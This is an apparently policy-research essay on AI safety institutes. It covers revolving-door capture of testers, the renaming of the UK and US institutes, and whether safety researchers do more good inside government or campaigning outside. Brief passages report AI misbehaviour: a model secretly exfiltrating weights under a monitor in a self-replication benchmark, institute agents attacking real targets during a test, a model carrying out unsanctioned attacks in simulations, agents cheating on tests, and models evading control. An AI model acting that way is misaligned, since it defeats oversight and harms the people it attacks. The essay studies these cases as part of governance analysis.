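The strongest evidence that the hope of a job distorts decisions comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers about 1.02 million decisions on patent applications. It matches each decision to the examiner who made it and the law firm that filed the application, then identifies which firms later hired examiners.

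Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, or roughly 8 to 12 extra approvals per 100 applications. These patents were also worse, receiving 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents.

The gap is unlikely to come from examiners picking out easy applications from firms they liked, because the patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each technical group. Differences in how lenient examiners are overall, or in how well firms write applications, also explain little of it. The gap shrank only a little when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners.

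Three further results make it less likely that examiners simply came to respect certain firms and later applied to work there. Examiners who later left were also lenient towards other firms in their eventual employer's postal district, where they might have hoped to work. They favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

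Officials who hope for a job can learn what pleases employers without making a deal, just by watching which of their colleagues get hired. A bribe, by contrast, requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, as De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*.

### SEC lawyers who became tougher

Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, suggests the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms, and 37 had left for other kinds of employer.

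The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. In cases that involved damages, lawyers who left for law firms won more than their colleagues, but otherwise they did no better or worse.

The difference was larger among lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had 28% higher damages than cases handled by those who joined a firm in the middle of the range. They were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Lawyers who want to defend companies against the SEC seem to have a reason to show how well they can prosecute such companies.

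However, on some measures, lawyers heading for these specialist firms were softer if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. Such firms may be hiring for contacts more than skill.

The study also covered only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges, so it couldn't detect a lawyer who quietly persuaded colleagues not to file any. Michael Smallberg of the watchdog POGO made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. This gap is serious for AI, because much of a tester's influence lies in deciding whether a result is worth raising.

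Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on SEC staff inconclusive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they worry more about the heads of SEC divisions, who may bring cultural biases with them. The same concern applies to AISI, because both technical leaders who shaped its early work came from AI companies.

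### Nursing-home inspectors

Both American studies measured only what officials did. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) examined both the actions and the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors. It found three separate attitudes that people group together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes face in meeting standards, and being reluctant to take tough enforcement action.

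Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry were less tough in their attitudes. Those who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify with the industry and sympathise with its problems. But the inspectors' attitudes, career histories and job hopes explained little about how tough they were in practice. So an AI official who speaks warmly about a company may still report its failures accurately, and a survey of officials' opinions would be a poor test of capture.

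Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave. An agency can therefore become more lenient over time without anyone changing their mind. The same could happen at an AI institute if the people who most want to confront companies get frustrated and resign. AISI could check for this by asking departing staff, in confidence, whether managers had overruled their findings.

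### When does the prospect of a job reward toughness?

The patent and SEC results conflict less than they first appear to. The patent study tested whether examiners favoured a particular future employer, while the main SEC result measures how tough lawyers were in general. A lawyer could be tough on most defendants and still go easy on one law firm's clients. But deHaan and colleagues tested for some kinds of favouritism, such as leniency towards law firms that had worked on cases alongside the lawyer's future employer, and most of these tests found none.

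The jobs also differ in how strictness affects the future employer. A strict patent examiner hurts the law firm by refusing its clients patents, but a strict SEC lawyer does little harm to a firm of defence lawyers and may even bring it business, because frightened companies hire defence lawyers. The table compares both jobs with testing models at a body like AISI or CAISI. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has studied AI testers in this way.

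| | Patent examiners | SEC trial lawyers | AI testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely future employer | Law firms whose applications they judge | Law firms that defend accused companies | AI companies whose models they test |
| Cost of toughness to that employer | Fewer and narrower patents | Little, and perhaps more business | Delays and bad publicity, but also useful warnings |
| Who checks the work | A busy supervisor, often barely | Opposing lawyers, and sometimes a judge | Colleagues and managers |
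| What outsiders can see | Each decision, but rarely its quality | The charges and penalties | Whatever the institute publishes |

The most worrying similarity between AI testers and patent examiners is that both judge companies that are likely to hire them later. The pay gap is much wider for AI testers. Patent examiners typically earn $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, and the private sector pays them from about $100,000 up to $160,000. Some AISI staff have turned down offers worth millions. Patent examiners showed more favouritism when employers were hiring. If AI testers do the same, relying on their good intentions is especially risky during the current competition for AI talent.

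On the other hand, a tester who finds a way round a model's safeguards demonstrates a skill that AI companies want in their own safety teams. Testers who hope for a company job could therefore have good reason to look hard for flaws and report them privately, but be less willing to say in public that the company should delay a release. If so, counting the flaws an institute finds would not reveal this reluctance. A better test would compare the testers' private findings with what the institute published or recommended.

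The temptation is stronger for some people than for others. A senior researcher who left OpenAI for AISI can probably get another company job without pleasing anyone. A junior tester who has never worked at a leading company can't be so sure, and neither can a specialist at the EU AI Office whose contract is about to end. The patent examiners who moved to law firms were mostly junior too. AI Office staff who build legal cases have an advantage, though, because their work is closer to that of the SEC lawyers. A company may challenge it in court, and a law firm might hire them for having done it well.

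AISI tests too few models to repeat the patent study. If patent examiners normally approve 67% of applications but approve 75.5% of those from a future employer, about the smallest effect Tabakovic and Wollmann found, researchers would need around 440 decisions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An institute that tests a few dozen models a year won't have that many for a long time. AI institutes therefore have to choose safeguards using evidence from other fields.

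### Recusal and the sale of shares

Recusal means staying out of decisions in which you have a personal interest. It blocks the most direct conflicts, such as a tester judging a model that their spouse's company built. It can also keep people out of decisions about a recent employer, where old friendships and loyalties are strongest.

Barring former company staff from evaluating their old employer's models keeps them away from the models they understand best. It could also leave them with little to do, because there are few leading companies and a report on one model usually compares it with several others. A former Anthropic researcher, for example, might have little work left after avoiding every evaluation that involved Claude. A narrower rule would let the researcher help design the tests and run them on other companies' models, while someone else interpreted the results for Claude.

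Someone also has to enforce the rule. Wei and colleagues heard that US government reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics officials don't know what jobs at AI companies involve. They suggest giving ethics offices more money and AI-specific training.

The evidence doesn't support excluding former industry staff altogether. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. Makkai and Braithwaite's findings on the attitudes of former senior managers may justify more caution about hiring them.

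An official who owns part of an AI company gains when its value rises, whatever they think of its safety. Selling the shares removes this financial interest instead of managing it. Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to chair AISI, but the four officials in Birhane and colleagues' sample had kept their shares. Selling doesn't remove conflicts of interest that come from friendships or future jobs.

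Selling shares to avoid a conflict of interest can cost a person a lot of money. Employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth in shares, and they may have to give up those that haven't vested. US law lets many officials postpone capital gains tax on these sales, but it doesn't compensate them for the gains they would have made by staying at the company.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is meant to make the prospect of a job less tempting by delaying the reward, but many such rules are narrower than they sound. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not personally appear before the SEC for clients for one year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. A rule like this stops former officials from using their contacts openly, but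 it does little to reduce the temptation while they are still in office, because they can take the job as soon as they leave.

Requiring officials to step aside once they start negotiating for a job, as US law does, is not enough either, because the hope of being hired can influence them well before then. Patent examiners favoured firms that never hired them, apparently because they saw those firms as possible employers.

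A stricter rule would ban officials from working for any company they had recently tested. The patent study indirectly supports such a ban, since favouritism weakened when firms stopped hiring. But Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding from their results alone that a ban is justified. A ban could put talented people off joining, and the prospect of a good job may make officials work harder. The SEC results suggest that a ban could also remove a reason for officials to be tough. deHaan and colleagues add that an agency that bans these moves will probably have to pay more or accept weaker recruits.

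These problems are worse in AI. A year away from the most advanced models would leave a researcher badly out of date, and most of the people an institute wants either come from companies or could easily join one. Paying people during the wait would help. As an illustration, if 15 AISI staff left for companies each year and the government paid each £100,000 to wait, the bill would be £1.5 million, a little over 2% of AISI's budget. The institute could also limit the ban to companies whose models the person had tested in the previous year, and shorten it for junior staff.

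### Disclosure

Disclosure lets other people see a possible conflict and decide how much to trust the official's work, but it doesn't block any route by itself. The SEC requires former employees to file a notice if they represent clients before it within two years of leaving. Former staff filed 789 of these notices in five years, some within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop Revolving Door*. The rule allowed a watchdog to count these moves, though it didn't stop people from making them.

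Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Still, transparency hinders recruitment less than any other safeguard, because an honest applicant gives up only some privacy. AI institutes could publish how many staff leave for each company and how long before leaving they last tested that company's models. Because the institutes have so few staff, they might have to combine several years of data to avoid identifying individuals.

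### Rotation

Rotation is meant to limit the effect of personal relationships on judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants full time, and has traditionally moved them after no more than seven years at one plant. An inspector who sees the same engineers every day may become reluctant to embarrass them, while a newcomer is more likely to question something that everyone else has got used to. But departing inspectors take years of knowledge about the plant with them, and often have to move their families. The seven-year limit shows that a safety regulator can operate despite these drawbacks, but not how much capture rotation prevents.

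Seven years at one company would be far too long in AI, where companies replace their models every few months. Institutes could move testers between companies every year or so, and would lose less by doing so than nuclear regulators do, since many of the same tests work on any company's model. Government evaluators stationed inside AI companies would need rotation more than testers who work from their own offices. But rotation would do less to break up friendships than it does in the nuclear industry, because AI researchers at different companies often know one another already.

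### Changing the job instead of the person

Makkai and Braithwaite think restricting who may move between industry and government is a mistake. They think capture happens in particular situations and is not a lasting trait of people with a certain career history. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, similarly complain that people argue about the revolving door as though it were a single practice with the same effects everywhere.

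The patent office is an example of a bad situation, because the examiner's name appeared on the cover sheet of letters to the law firm and supervisors had little time to check decisions. AISI already avoids part of this problem, because companies agreed not to make individual testers identify themselves. It could add two more safeguards without putting off good applicants. A second team, with enough time to do it properly, could review any decision not to report a worrying result. Testers could also write down before an evaluation which scores would lead them to recommend a delay, which would make it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.

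Changing the situation may also be the best available remedy for cultural capture, which many of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought no targeted measure could fix. Kwak (2016) admits in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that such capture is hard even to detect, because every regulatory decision has many causes and nobody collects data on officials' friendships. Hiring people from varied backgrounds could help, because former AI company researchers would notice their shared assumptions more easily if they worked alongside biologists, accident investigators and former police officers.

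Personal conflict-of-interest rules do little about the other two routes, even though agenda-setting was the experts' most common concern. An official with no shares, no industry friends and no wish to leave government can still depend on a company's account of its own model. To reduce that dependence, governments need their own computing power, staff who can run tests without the company's help, and legal access to internal records. To keep companies from setting the agenda, officials can consult people outside the industry before writing a first draft, when it is still easy to add a question that no company has raised.

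## Does the safety agenda survive inside a host institution?

A researcher can resist every kind of capture and still end up working on something other than the risk that brought them into government. Unlike capture, which changes the answers officials give, this dilution changes the questions they work on. If a manager moves a tester from loss of control to online fraud, the tester may judge every fraud case honestly without changing their beliefs. Requiring officials to sell shares or wait a year before joining a company would not prevent this.

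A change of priorities doesn't always dilute the safety agenda. When models become much better at hacking, a government has good reason to move staff to work on that risk, and a researcher who objects may be wrong about what matters most. Calling the change dilution is fairer when the host's politics or convenience explains it better than the evidence does.

### How the work changes

The most direct cause is a new mandate. Ten days after renaming the UK institute in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs that he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and had given it a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute's blog had no post mainly about open-weight models or crime in the year before the renaming, but in the year after it published one on managing the risks of open-weight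 models, one on AI-enabled crime and one on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Hosts also prefer risks that staff can measure now. A minister can understand the score from a hacking test, but nobody has a similar measure for the slow weakening of a democracy. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists "threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market" among the large-scale risks the institute wants to model. Its main published work on jobs since then is a pilot study, run with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. Productivity figures are useful for predicting job losses, but they are also easier to collect than evidence of those losses and more welcome to a government that wants growth.

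Safety researchers can sometimes benefit from this preference for numbers by breaking a speculative risk into tasks that can be scored. To study whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, the institute built a benchmark of 50 tasks. In one, a model secretly tries to send out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, and a second model watches for signs of it. The resulting score helps the subject survive inside the host institution. But passing all 50 tasks would show only that a model could copy itself, and the original worry was also about whether it would and whether people could stop it.

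Researchers soften their language so that officials will keep reading, as did the organisations behind the joint submission that CeSIA refused to sign. The 2025 agenda opens with economic growth and says that the government must address security risks to build public trust and ensure safe adoption. Much later, it warns that models may become able to "autonomously cause catastrophic harms". Anyone who reads the whole document will see that warning. But if a new minister takes the opening literally and treats building trust in AI as the institute's purpose, the institute will find it harder to explain findings that should reduce that trust.

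Urgent requests can also displace long-term work. None of the institute's 33 posts in the year after the renaming was mainly about AI's hacking ability, but nine of the next 39 were. The increase is consistent with the alarm over Mythos in 2026, though blog posts don't show how staff divided their time or what they put aside.

### From "Safety" to "Security" in the UK

The UK government's 2023 founding paper for the institute took a broad view of safety. Its plans for testing effects on society covered psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and democracy, alongside misuse and loss of control. In February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The original plans included testing for bias but not for freedom of speech,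 so only the exclusion of bias narrowed them.

In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The blog partly supports them, because none of the 23 posts in the year before the renaming was mainly about bias or discrimination. Dropping the subject probably ended little published work, but it removed the prospect of future work on it. Kyle told MPs that his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. Burnham has since broken up that department, so it is harder to tell who is now responsible for the subject.

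The table sorts the posts on the AI Security Institute's blog by title and one-line summary. Some posts could fit in two rows, so small differences mean little.

| Main subject | Year before the renaming | Year after | 14 February to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Misuse, including hacking and crime | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Influence on people's opinions and behaviour | 1 | 2 | 2 |
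| Society and the economy | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Methods, several risks at once, or news | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 39 |

Work on democracy survived under the heading of human influence. After the renaming, the institute published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and another, in the journal *Science*, of how AI persuades people. Work on loss of control held up even better, accounting for 21% of all posts in the year after the renaming and 28% in 2026, so the extra work on hacking doesn't seem to have displaced it. Two of the 2026 posts on loss of control concern the institute's own agents, which had attacked real targets during a test, but the share would still be 24% without them. The only topic that may have lost ground in 2026 is society and the economy, which fell from three posts to one, though that could easily be chance.

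The renaming's effect on the safety agenda therefore depends on whose agenda it was. Researchers who worry about discrimination lost a government institute that had promised to study it, while for those who worry about losing control of AI, only the name changed.

### Two new names in the US

The US institute also began with a broad remit. When the Commerce Department set it up in late 2023, its work included standards for testing models, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and research on AI's known effects and emerging risks. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 2025) gave the renamed centre, CAISI, six duties, including focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assessing foreign AI systems, and helping guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

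The list omits loss of control, bias and individual rights. It does tell the centre to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. Safety researchers worry about hidden misbehaviour in any country's advanced models.

Opinions differed on how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie, writing for the group. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the renaming "more than cosmetic". Carson was right about testing models for dangerous abilities, which continued. But the remit supports Stanciuc, because many safety researchers join a government to work on risks that nobody can yet demonstrate.

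NIST's list of updates gives few dates, but it has about a dozen entries from CAISI's first year. Two assess models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and at least four are about how to measure AI. The others include a programme on AI agents and agreements with other organisations. None of the summaries mentions loss of control. Before it was renamed CAISI, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of American models.

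The second renaming is a useful comparison because it left the remit unchanged. It followed Trump's order on terminology, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the same six duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

| | AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
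|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the remit | Bias and discrimination | Authenticating AI content, and AI's wider effects on society | Nothing |
| Kept | Misuse, safeguards, influence, loss of control | Tests for dangerous abilities, voluntary standards | All six duties |
| Added | Criminal misuse team, closer defence ties | Assessing foreign AI, opposing foreign regulation | The term "super intelligence" |
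| Published afterwards | Much more on misuse and loss of control | Measurement methods and Chinese models | Advice on AI incidents, a draft on measuring uplift |

It is too early to judge CAISSI's output, since it has had the name for only about two months. But its advice on AI incidents covers agents that act outside their instructions, which is close to loss of control. Its website also features a research post about agents that cheat on tests. Staff can evidently still work on a subject outside their remit if they present it as a security incident or a measurement problem. How long they can do so depends on whether their managers are willing to interpret the remit broadly.

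The new vocabulary also makes warnings harder to convey. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but federal staff now have to use the term for ordinary AI systems too. A CAISSI tester who wanted to warn ministers abroad or members of Congress that a model was approaching superintelligence in the old sense would first have to explain how it differed from all the other "SI systems" on the market.

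### Defence partners and the AI Now Institute's criticism

When the UK institute was renamed, it also entered a closer partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. Companies were starting to supply frontier models for national security work. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argued that attackers can exploit weaknesses in these models and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear such systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

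The government had given her some reason for that last concern. When it announced AISI's new name, it also announced an agreement between Anthropic and another government unit on using AI in public services and scientific research. The government would be testing Anthropic's models while looking for ways to use them.

Michael Birtwhistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, complained instead that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

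Kyle's letter to MPs contains material for a reply, although it doesn't mention either critic. After listing weapons, cyberattacks and crime, he wrote that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. On this view, calling the work "security" protected it, because ministers find it hard to cut security spending and loss of control can count as a security risk just as a cyberattack can.

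AISI's research shows that the safety work survived. The 2025 agenda kept a team on autonomous systems, which studies whether models can get round the controls on them and whether they are inclined to. That November the institute reported alignment tests of three of Anthropic's Claude models, including one not yet released. The AI Security Institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) describes ten papers for a major machine-learning conference, on subjects from misuse safeguards to loss of control. A month later its flagship report on AI trends included simplified tests of self-replication and of AI speeding up its own development.

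The funding also supports the reply. The first 60 grants for alignment research came a year after the renaming, from a fund that had reached £27 million. AISI's programme on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI across society, made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or about £4 million at most. But part of the £27 million came from partners outside AISI, so it overstates how much of its own money the government put into alignment.

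None of this shows that the new name protected the safety work. AISI's technical staff more than tripled between 2024 and 2026, which would have raised its output under any name, and models that misbehaved during tests gave it more to study. Better evidence would be a record of ministers dropping a plan to cut work on loss of control because the work counted as security, but no such record is public. The US case does show that security language isn't enough, since CAISI's remit uses it heavily but leaves out loss of control.

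The reply also doesn't address Khlaaf's concerns about military systems and independent testing, because more alignment research settles neither. Kyle's description of the defence partnership is somewhat reassuring. He said the two bodies assess models' "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning knowledge that could serve both research and weapons, and testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon is different from approving it for the army. But AISI leaves the details of this work out of its research agenda, and none of the 72 posts since the renaming is about testing a system that armed forces use. There is no public sign that AISI has approved a military system without proper scrutiny, or that it has examined one as thoroughly as Khlaaf asked.

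### Do embedded researchers fill coverage gaps?

Part of the case for embedding safety researchers is that they could work on possible futures that hardly anyone is studying. If the host institution chooses their work, they may only add to research that is already popular.

According to its founding paper, AISI would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. That promise should have prevented this. The minister's foreword also warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". That danger is central to *Gradual Disempowerment*, yet it was missing from the founding paper's list of things to test and from the large-scale social risks that the 2025 agenda gives as examples. It seems to have been dropped between the foreword and the work plan, well before the institute was renamed.

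A simple measure of coverage is the share of an institution's output on risks that neither AI companies nor the host would otherwise study. Work on hacking doesn't count because companies do a great deal of it. The study of office productivity doesn't count because the government had a unit for the future of work and would probably have studied the question anyway.

Of AISI's 72 posts since the renaming, 46 deal mainly with a particular kind of risk, and four of those are about society and the economy. Excluding the productivity study leaves three, or 7% of the 46: the systemic safety grants, a plan for studying society's resilience to AI, and an analysis of how people use 177,000 tools built for AI agents. Adding the four posts on human influence raises the share to 15%, which is generous because companies also study persuasion and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want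 to hear).

The answer depends on whether loss of control counts as neglected. Including its 18 posts would bring the share to 25 out of 46, or 54%. One argument for including it is that few governments would study it without people from the safety field, and the gap in CAISI's remit partly supports this. The case against is stronger on the measure as defined, because the leading companies have alignment teams and the UK government had listed loss of control as a priority by November 2023, before it hired most of AISI's staff. People from the safety field may have helped to put it on that list, but the count would not include that earlier influence.

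So the best rough estimate is 7% to 15%. On this evidence, AISI's researchers have mostly worked on risks the safety field already knew about, and little of their published work covers the slow economic and political futures.

The measure has some serious faults. It counts a short post about a software tool as much as a large experiment. It omits secret work, which probably includes a good deal of research on biology and chemistry. It also gives no credit for checking a company's claims. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI studies this risk too, but it also sells the model, so an outside test is worth having even when many others study the same risk. A low score therefore casts much more doubt on whether AISI closes coverage gaps than on whether its work is useful.

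AISI could produce a better figure with little effort. When managers approve a project, they could record who proposed it and who else they expect to study the same risk, then check two years later whether anybody else did. If nearly all the projects on neglected risks came from researchers, and nearly all those on widely studied risks came from ministers, AISI would have a good argument for letting its staff choose more of their own work.

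## When does one more person inside do more good than one outside?

If a host institution mostly gives safety researchers work that somebody else would have done, they might achieve more outside it, by campaigning for a law or doing independent research. The impact of inside and outside work is hard to compare because campaigners publish counts of their supporters, while an insider's best work may be a memo that only one minister reads.

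### The case for working inside

Charbel-Raphael, the head of the French think tank CeSIA, has done both kinds of work and argues for insiders in *The invisible side of AI governance*. His first point is that few people make the decisions. In France, he thinks his time is better spent on the two or three people in the executive who matter for AI policy than on the whole parliament. The president's office sets the long-term direction. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does and what France brings to the G7. Parliament has less to do because most of the law on AI comes from the EU.

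When so few people matter and they all know one another, a bad first meeting does a lot of harm. At first, Charbel-Raphael used what he calls "the bazooka", delivering an urgent warning whatever the official wanted to discuss. He now advises newcomers to be useful first, by finding out what the official is working on that month and sending a short note about it, even if it has little to do with catastrophe. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the adviser's real concern, and by then will trust the answer. But Charbel-Raphael warns that an adviser who never explains the risks becomes a sycophant.

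An employee can build trust with colleagues faster than a visitor can, because the employee is there to help when they need it every day. But the more an employee helps with the institution's other work, the less time they have for AI safety.

He also argues that people undervalue inside work because they can't see it. He lists 14 questions about who was behind important steps in AI policy, such as who convinced Rishi Sunak that AI was dangerous and who set up a whistleblower channel at the EU AI Office. He doesn't know the answers to many of them. About 70% of CeSIA's own work is private memos and letters, and he guesses that 90% of policy work inside administrations is largely invisible. The list shows that somebody did important work out of sight, but it is weaker evidence that safety researchers did it, or that the same things wouldn't have happened without them.

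His best example comes from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A working group there was drafting a report on red lines, meaning limits that AI developers and users should never cross. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave, so it left out loss of control almost entirely. CeSIA objected and drafted a section on behaviour, which the group added.

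Unlike most claims of hidden influence, this one can be checked against an earlier draft, which shows roughly what the report would have looked like without CeSIA, unless somebody else had noticed the gap. The effect on AI companies is less certain, since UNESCO can't make any of them obey a red line. CeSIA had nobody on UNESCO's staff, so the example supports getting access to the people drafting the document. An embedded researcher has that access by default, but a trusted outsider can sometimes get it too.

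### What insiders may miss

One of the objections Charbel-Raphael reports to his own position is that insiders only propose what officials already find acceptable. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI makes this point about CeSIA, which judges itself by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Officials are most likely to cite language they were already comfortable with, so an organisation that tries to maximise citations may be adapting to governments while believing that it is changing them. The UNESCO section partly answers this objection, because it added a subject that the drafters had left out, but one section doesn't show how often that happens.

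Another objection is that access depends on who is in the cabinet and may end with an election. Charbel-Raphael accepts that changes in legislatures and public opinion are slower to achieve but harder for one hostile administration to undo. Losing access is a bigger problem for a think tank that advises a minister than for a civil servant, who normally stays when the minister goes. But the US institute's troubles in 2026 show that a government job doesn't guarantee lasting access either.

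A colleague of his suggested that insiders could not have pushed at all without outside pressure. He partly agrees, because English-language press coverage of AI risk made many officials easier to approach, but he says that "someone still had to walk through" the doors it opened. CeSIA itself relies on public opinion. It commissioned a poll in which French people supported red lines for AI by nine to one, and it uses the result to tell political advisers that they can safely back the idea.

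A technical disagreement underlies these arguments. Insiders tend to believe that many imperfect safeguards add up, so they value getting one more into an official document. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in five and fail independently, fewer than one in 100 will get past all three. But a very capable model might use the same ability to evade every safeguard, and then the three together would still miss one in five. Outsiders who expect this see little point in adding a fourth safeguard and want a complete change of approach. Charbel-Raphael replies that some safeguards also produce evidence. If monitoring caught a model deliberately evading control, governments might become willing to do much more.

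### ControlAI's campaign among legislators

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, takes almost the opposite approach. Its staff brief as many legislators as they can, tell them directly that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and then ask them to say so in public. According to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the campaign first tried to raise awareness and build a coalition, and only later argued for a ban.

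The campaign has grown quickly. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 offices in the US Congress, according to ControlAI (2026). By early May, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, is one of its leading supporters in the Lords (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

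Samuel Buteau has done most of the campaign's work in Canada. He was a senior safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group before he joined ControlAI. Since July 2025 he has given more than 200 briefings to over 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian parliament by his own count of its members (Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*). More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the Canadian statement, and the work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Few researchers at a large institute could point to as much that probably would not have happened without them.

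ControlAI has had less success with governments. It drafted a British bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). A US bill has the same aim (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

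A peer also asked that month what talks the government was holding with other countries about regulating superintelligence. The answer of 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeated that existing regulators would oversee most AI at the point of use, and mentioned AISI's work with its counterparts abroad. Insiders can therefore unintentionally make a campaigner's job harder, because a minister who is asked for a law can point to a respected institute. The government might have given the same answer without AISI.

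*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a favourable assessment of the campaign, compares it with eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, on how fast they recruited parliamentarians and with how many staff. It concludes that more money for this outreach would be "among the most cost-effective interventions" for people who take extinction from AI seriously. That may be right, but an MP can sign a statement with little effort or risk, and a campaign that gathers signatures quickly could still fail to change a law. The assessment also credits ControlAI with a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026, which is closer to the kind of result that matters.

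Charbel-Raphael has doubts about the method. He says legislators who sign a statement are rarely in a position to act on it, and campaigners who hold out for a ban may neglect smaller measures that could pass, such as compulsory incident reporting. He still thinks the method suits Britain better than France, because British prime ministers come from Parliament and have to listen to their own MPs. If he had three times the staff, he would put a third of them on similar work in France.

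Campaigners outside government and AISI's directors inside it could both claim some credit for Burnham's November warning about losing control of AI. The campaigners had spent almost two years briefing MPs before the directors wrote to him, and nobody outside his office can tell whether the briefings or the letter mattered more.

### A simple model

A researcher choosing between a post inside and work outside can break the question into four parts. The model below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

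Let *d* be the chance that the host faces a decision that matters during the researcher's time there, and *h* the chance that the researcher is still in the post and has people's attention when it comes. Let *i* be how much the researcher raises the chance of a good decision compared with whoever would otherwise hold the post. The net gain from going inside is *d* × *h* × *i* − *o*, where *o* is the value of the outside work the researcher gives up, measured in the same way.

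Suppose a researcher inside an institution has a 30% chance of being in the post when an important decision arises, a 50% chance of being present and heard, and, if heard, raises the chance of a good decision by four percentage points. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.006, which is about one extra good decision for every 167 such researchers. If a change of government cuts the chance of being heard to 10%, the gain falls to 0.0012.

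| Case | *d* | *h* | *i* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
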